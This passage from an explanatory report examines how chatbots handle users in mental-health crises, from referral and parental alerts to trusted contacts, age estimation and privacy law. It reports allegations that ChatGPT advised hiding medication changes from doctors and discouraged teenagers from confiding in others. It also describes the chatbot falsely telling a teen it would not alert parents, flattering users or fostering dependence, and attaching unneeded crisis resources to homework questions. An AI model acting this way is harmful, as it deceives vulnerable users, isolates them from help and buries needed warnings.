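A court may never decide whether the allegations are true. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media. A settlement can provide money and safety measures without a finding on what happened to any particular child. Even a verdict that OpenAI misled consumers would not establish how often ChatGPT tells a teenager to keep a secret.

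### Whether anyone else knew

Few of these sources recorded whether users hid their problems, or their use of a chatbot, from other people.

| Source | What it records about hiding things from others |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's traffic estimate | Nothing on whether users had told anyone |
| Sharma and colleagues | Mentions of users who hid symptoms or could not tell professionals how bad things were, but no rate |
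| Moore and colleagues | A code for users who say they feel alone, but none for hiding chatbot use |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Posts about things that are hard to tell people, but no theme about hiding the chatbot |
| The Wan suit | An allegation that ChatGPT advised hiding medication changes from doctors |
| Arizona's suit | An allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in others |

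Loneliness is a poor measure of how much people hide. A widower may feel alone even though his daughter knows everything about his illness, and a teenager with plenty of friends may not tell any of them that she makes herself vomit.

Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that many vulnerable users have someone they could tell. In most conversations where users seemed moderately or severely vulnerable, they had some support, though with gaps. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude came from people who had nobody else or had rejected other support. The summaries mention relatives who did not know the full situation and people who saw a therapist but hid their symptoms.

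The two groups need different help. Someone with no support needs a new person to talk to, while someone who hides his symptoms from a therapist might only need a chatbot to help him work out what to say at his next appointment.

### People who went on to talk to someone

Chatbots can also lead people back to others. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study practised romantic conversations with an AI and gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. Both this user and the teenager who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school were comfortable with the chatbot because the stakes were low, but that comfort held the teenager back.

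In Ajmani and colleagues' study, the people in crisis who sought professional care after talking to AI are closer to the cases in the lawsuits. As with the harmful cases, their reports leave it unclear whether the AI changed what they did. Someone who already had a therapist might have called the therapist anyway, and someone who stopped a medicine after consulting a chatbot might have stopped without it.

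Limbic, the NHS referral tool, is the best-documented route from a chatbot to a clinician because each referral leaves a record at the service. General chatbots leave no such record. The users in Moore and colleagues' logs were chosen because things had gone badly, yet the chatbots often discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. The logs do not show how many of those users called anyone. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some heavily reliant users avoided other support even though Claude had recommended it, so a recommendation alone cannot count as a success.

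### Why cases cannot give a rate

A single authentic log can prove that a chatbot once encouraged a suicidal user. To estimate how often this happens, researchers also need to know how many suicidal users talked to chatbots and what happened to the rest. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusions, so their 19 participants cannot be used to estimate the rate.

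Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in crisis talk to a chatbot. It leads 900 of them to get help, makes 100 worse, and doesn't affect the rest. If one in five of the harmful cases becomes public but only one in 200 of the helpful ones, the public will hear of 20 people the chatbot harmed and four or five it helped. Harm will look more than four times as common as help, even though the chatbot helped nine times as many people as it harmed.

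Legal complaints and news reports are probably somewhat biased toward cases of harm. Families sue over a death, and reporters write about it. If a chatbot persuades a woman to see a doctor about a lump, she has no reason to call a lawyer and may not want anyone to know how long she waited.

But many harmful cases never become public either. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who acted on a false belief did not recognise it as false, so they would not have volunteered for a study of people harmed by chatbots. Families can't complain about conversations they don't know about. People who are ashamed of a problem are also less likely to donate their chats or describe them to a psychiatrist. Companies, however, have a reason to publicise the people their products have helped.

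The number of users at risk of suicide also makes individual deaths hard to interpret. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT, some of them will die by suicide even if the chatbot always responds well. A death soon after a conversation is a reason to examine the log, but it does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. Nor does survival show that the chatbot helped, because most suicidal people survive, and a user who is alive a month later may have survived despite what the chatbot said.

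## Safeguards that bring a person back in, and what is known of their effects

When a user types that he wants to die, a chatbot can show him a helpline number, and the company that runs the chatbot can alert someone he knows. But some people confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody is watching, so a safeguard that alerts someone may silence the people who most need somebody to notice.

### Whether people stop talking if someone may find out

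If this worry is right, people who know that a company can alert someone should disclose less than people who think the chat is private, especially about the problems they most want to hide. Gratch and colleagues' experiment gives some support, since believing that a person was listening made people more afraid of judgement, but it did not involve alerts or relatives.

Research on adolescents' health offers a closer comparison. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which only 1% would report suicidal thoughts when told that the researchers would share information with parents, compared with 8% when promised confidentiality. If the two figures come from similar groups, seven in eight of the adolescents who would speak in confidence would keep quiet if their parents could be told. The figures may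 describe what adolescents expected to do rather than what they did. A questionnaire also offers no comfort or advice, for which a teenager using a chatbot might accept some risk of discovery.

Suppose the same ratio applied to 100 teenagers who would tell a private chatbot that they were suicidal. If they knew about the alerts, only 12 or 13 would still tell it. Even a perfect alert system would then reach only those teenagers' parents, and the others would lose any help the chatbot's answer might have given them. But without alerts, no parent would hear from the company.

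*Characterizing Silence*, a paper on adolescents who hide suicidal thoughts, cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had not confided in anyone. One reason they stay silent is to avoid a hospital stay. A chatbot that sends alerts could make a parent the first person to know, but these teenagers also have the strongest reasons to avoid using it.

Parental alerts can't deter a teenager from confiding in a chatbot if she doesn't know about them. But she hasn't agreed to them, and she will find out when a parent receives one and talks to her about it. She may then stop confiding in the chatbot or open an account her parents don't know about.

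### Crisis detection and referral

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of suicidal intent, refuse to describe methods and direct the user to a helpline. Only the user sees this referral, so it should discourage fewer people from speaking openly than an alert to someone else would, but it works only if the user acts on it.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that experts had compared replies to 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The company picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the result does not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so another clinician would have accepted some of the replies counted as failures.

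Warning signs may also be spread over several chats. A man might write on Monday that he has found a new home for his dog, and ask on Thursday how many of his tablets would be dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. The announcement gives no starting rate, so if 39% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 60% to 83%. The summaries also conflict with some users' wish to have earlier chats forgotten, and a user who starts a new chat for that reason may not know that a note remains.

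The most detailed outside test comes from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* compares replies before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers entered the same prompts in both periods, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

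| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the psychiatrists thought none of the 30 needed one. A teenager who sees the same advice every time she mentions her homework may no longer read it when she needs it.

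The rise in advice to tell a trusted adult is more encouraging, since Varadarajan and colleagues linked suggestions to contact a friend or relative with actually doing so. However, the model may have changed between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused these differences.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. One tester wrote that the edges of a deep cut would not stay closed and that she could not tell her mother. A nurse would want to know whether she was safe and whether the wound was still bleeding. Like the pharmacist's question about the stairs, these questions can reveal a danger, and asking them doesn't require telling anyone else.

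All these tests scored the chatbot's words. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that such evaluations have not been shown to predict what happens to real users at high risk. They add that safety tests often assume people recognise when they are in crisis, want clinical help and can follow a referral.

### How many alerts would be false

Alerting another person requires a more accurate detector than showing a helpline number, because a false alarm can expose a private conversation. The following example assumes that OpenAI's estimate is correct and 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but its error rates are invented. The detector catches 80% of these users, and the table shows the weekly results for one million users at three false-alarm rates.

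| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed users | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 999 | 300 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 4,993 | 300 | 81% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 9,985 | 300 | 89% |

The share of alerts that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of real cases the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags. Because *b* is small, even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.5% of other users produces about four false alerts for every correct one.

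Human reviewers can remove many false alerts. Suppose they confirm 90% of the correct alerts in the middle row and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. They would then send 1,579 notifications, of which 32% would be false, but the number of missed users would rise from 300 to 420.

Reviewing the alerts also takes a lot of staff. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the middle row implies about 6.2 million alerts a week. At five minutes per alert, the company would need roughly 12,900 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of users had signed up for alerts and the company reviewed only their chats, it would need about 130. A small team can therefore manage only if few people sign up or the detector flags far fewer conversations, but a stricter detector will miss more people.

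The calculation also explains why a company might wait for a pattern of worrying conversations. Among users whose earlier chats put their risk at 1.5%, ten times the base rate, only 29% of the detector's alerts would be false. But a company that waits would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

### Connecting the user directly to a person

A helpline number leaves the hardest step to the user, who has to ring a stranger and explain the problem again. With a direct connection, the company would bring a counsellor into the chat or place the call itself, ideally after the user agrees. The trigger could be the same as for a referral, but a false alarm would take up a counsellor's time, and someone who had come to the chatbot to avoid people might leave the chat.

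OpenAI's safeguards don't go this far. ChatGPT shows crisis services and encourages the user to contact them. Some specialised products go further. In Common Sense Media's tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call within 15 minutes, though to a parent or guardian rather than a crisis counsellor. This shows that a fast handoff is technically possible, but these apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and people install them expecting mental health support.

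Limbic, the NHS tool, also passes people to clinicians, but for planned referrals rather than emergencies. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, respondents were split on whether a chatbot should connect a suicidal user to a person straight away. This suggests that chatbots should offer the connection and let the user decline it, at least when the danger is not immediate.

### Trusted contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI began to let adults name someone whom the company may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the feature works:

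1. The user chooses one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation and must accept it within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests how to begin.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
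4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details of the chat.

The user chooses the contact in advance and gets a warning before the contact is messaged, which gives the user a chance to speak first. Someone who fears his father but trusts his aunt can name the aunt. But the warning also gives a frightened user time to say he was joking, and he can remove the contact at any time. The message contains no details, so the contact may not know what to make of it, although it links to advice on how to talk to someone at risk.

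Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. For *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer at NPR, the American radio network, set up a new ChatGPT account, and the app never mentioned the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work with voice and that ChatGPT may suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

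Low take-up would limit any benefit. If 5% of at-risk users had a contact, even perfect detection could alert someone in only 5% of serious cases, well short of the 25% needed in the earlier invented example. The people who sign up may also be those who already find it easiest to talk.

Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone in that state may be reluctant to name a friend as the contact who receives an alert, because he wants to spare her the trouble. Lockman also doubted that a chatbot could replace a trained clinician in helping someone choose a contact.

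### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. If the system detects possible self-harm and human reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). OpenAI accepts that some alarms will be false, but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

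OpenAI has since widened the alerts. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes added notices to parents when the company deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced alerts about eating disorders, which Common Sense Media says began on September 10, more than three weeks later.

Common Sense Media's testers tried to find out what sets off an alert. Using more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, they played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges, and one character asked for a plan to end her life. The testers received no alerts.

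They did receive alerts on two accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Before the teen version launched, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two, both within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single message is. If so, they involve the trade-off in the example above.

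OpenAI disputes the findings. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the company says it checks parents' identities before linking accounts, which can take several hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, so they may not have been able to send alerts yet. The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts also exaggerates the problem. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, but a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about the same child. The stronger evidence is that new accounts linked for longer also sent no alerts, though Common Sense Media does not say how many of these there were.

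Even a reliable alert would miss many families. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), although OpenAI tells the parent when they do. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with its controls in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but again gave no numbers.

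Parents also learn little from the alerts. They can't read the chats, and the two alerts after the launch did not include the time of the conversation. This protects the teenager's privacy, but parents can't tell whether to step in immediately or wait until after school.

Other companies are adopting similar alerts. Meta said in July 2026 that it would alert parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*). Google's Gemini could not report chats to parents in early November, but *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) describes signs that Google was building a way to do so.

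### Estimating a user's age

Teenagers who say they are adults get no parental alerts and none of the other protections for minors. OpenAI therefore estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. In *Building towards age prediction*, the company says it will apply the under-18 version when it is unsure and let adults prove their age to leave it. An adult mistaken for a minor would have a more restricted chatbot until he verified his age with an outside service, while a minor mistaken for an adult still gets the adult version.

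Testers from Common Sense Media used several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds and entered about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, middle school and summer camp. ChatGPT never moved an account to the teen version, even when the tester gave an age of 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The age-detection system may need more than a week of evidence, and OpenAI has not published its error rates. But a parent who sees the chatbot respond to her daughter as a 13-year-old could easily assume that the teen protections are on.

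Age estimation only determines which safeguards apply and doesn't alert anyone to a problem. Even when the system correctly identifies a teenager, it can't notify a parent unless the two have linked their accounts.

### Break reminders

A break reminder interrupts a long session and suggests that the user step away. Elapsed time or the number of messages triggers it, regardless of what the user has disclosed, and nobody else is notified, so it should not discourage anyone from disclosing things to the AI. But it appears whether the user is lonely at night or writing a long essay, and a user who takes the break won't necessarily talk to another person.

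OpenAI said in July 2026 that teenagers would get more frequent reminders. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two across nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts split over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the number of messages in a single chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each worry can keep going all evening without seeing one. The test did not measure whether reminders change how long real teenagers stay or what they do next.

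### Training chatbots to disagree

Making a chatbot less sycophantic protects privacy better than any other safeguard because it adds no observer. It also helps people who would never accept a referral. Developers can train the model to favor accuracy over approval, or instruct it to be objective, as Naveed and Fain did, though users liked the objective version less.

OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT too flattering. In *Artificial Sweeteners*, Winecoff (2025) argues for chatbots that challenge users with their consent, and that clinicians and patients help design. She warns that people may stop using a chatbot that constantly argues with them. A woman who turned to a chatbot because her family criticises everything she does could stop using it for this reason.

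OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to discourage emotional dependence. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the October 2025 model's replies met the company's standard 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Outside testers were less favourable in 2026. When they wrote that friends thought they talked to the chatbot too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to the chatbot.

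In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of American consumer protection agencies listed questions that companies had yet to answer, including whether they had compared how many users stayed with more and less flattering versions of a chatbot. Such a comparison would show how much business a company would lose by making its chatbot blunter, and how many vulnerable users the change might drive away.

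### Privacy, choice and emergency alerts

These safeguards have different aims. A company can keep conversations private and improve the AI's answers, encourage users to tell someone they choose, or notify someone in an emergency without the user's consent.

The case for privacy is strongest for people who would otherwise tell nobody. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of people who use general chatbots for mental health, recommends better data protection with legal oversight and little extra work for users. Many of the people interviewed assumed that companies behaved ethically but weren't sure that anyone checked. Alerts add to users' exposure because a reviewer at the company may read the conversation before a friend receives a message without details. But a private chatbot can't visit someone to check on them, and if its answer is wrong,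 nobody else will notice.

Some clinicians and people who have been suicidal support encouraging people to choose their own contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR about focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or struggled with suicidal thoughts. They wanted to be able to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. But the focus group participants came from peer support groups, so they had already learned to talk to others about suicide.

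The case for notifying someone without a person's consent is that the person may die before giving it. Researchers who study self-injury face the same decision. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* describes contacting parents as the usual first step when a minor is in imminent danger. If telling a parent could increase the risk, researchers should contact a therapist, a family doctor or a local clinic instead. They should also explain to parents that a questionnaire can't predict risk with certainty, and ask whether the news surprises them.

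ChatGPT's parental alert lacks that alternative. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An automated message to a linked parent could make such a situation worse, and a human reviewer who sees only the chat may struggle to tell whether the fear is justified.

Young people also have a claim to privacy. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom a competent child under 16 can consent to medical treatment without a parent's permission. They also cite a study in which 14-year-olds handled hypothetical treatment decisions about as competently as adults. A 15-year-old may reasonably expect a chatbot to keep a question about contraception as private as a doctor would. The argument for privacy is weaker if the 15-year-old discloses a plan to die that night, since doctors also break confidentiality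 in emergencies.

OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, Lauren Jonas, told Axios that the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy with safety, which is why parents get alerts but not transcripts. OpenAI has also said that it may involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among minors. A police visit may save a life, but it brings its own dangers for some families, so a false alarm that sends the police is much more serious than one that sends a parent an unnecessary text message.

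Whichever aim a company chooses, users need to know before they speak when it will alert someone. Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent and notifications were on. A teenager who believes this may say more than she otherwise would. If an alert then goes out, she will have good reason to distrust the next promise of confidentiality, even a doctor's.

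### Who else can see a chat

People who worry about alerts may overlook other ways a conversation can reach someone else. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats by default, as it does on adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out. A later request to delete the data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Governments can also ask for chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. These are few for a service with more than a billion weekly users, but they matter more to someone who could lose his liberty or his children if his secret came out. If a chatbot promises never to tell anyone, its operator can't guarantee that promise.

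### Laws and the federal inquiry

American states began to regulate companion chatbots in 2025. Their laws mostly require disclosure and referral, and do not require companies to alert a relative.

| Law | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbot operators must publish and follow a procedure for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services. Known minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. |
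| New York, AI companion law (in force since November 2025) | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (in force since August 2025) | Companies may not offer AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as administration, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. |
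| European Union, AI Act | Since February 2025, the act has banned AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was due to apply from August 2026. |

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could make them more comfortable confiding in it without making them more likely to tell a person. Legislators want the reminders to stop users from mistaking the chatbot for a friend, but Jin's shopping experiments suggest that embarrassed people find it easier to deal with something they know is a machine.

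Common Sense Media's testers worked in California. The missing break reminders could breach the state's SB 243, depending on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and whether separate chats count as one continuing conversation.

The Illinois law can stop a company from selling an AI therapist, but people can still tell a general chatbot about their depression. Someone who was too ashamed to see a human therapist may respond to the ban by turning to a product that nobody designed for therapy.

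From July 2027, California's law requires chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. A high count could mean good detection, many users in crisis or many false alarms. The count won't show how many people called a helpline, or how many stopped confiding in the chatbot after they saw the helpline's number.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI chatbots in September 2025 and ordered seven companies to provide information. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* describes the aim as finding out how the companies measure harm to children and teenagers. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can therefore ask for unpublished records, such as how many alerts the companies send, how many are false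 and whether teenagers stop using the chatbot afterwards.
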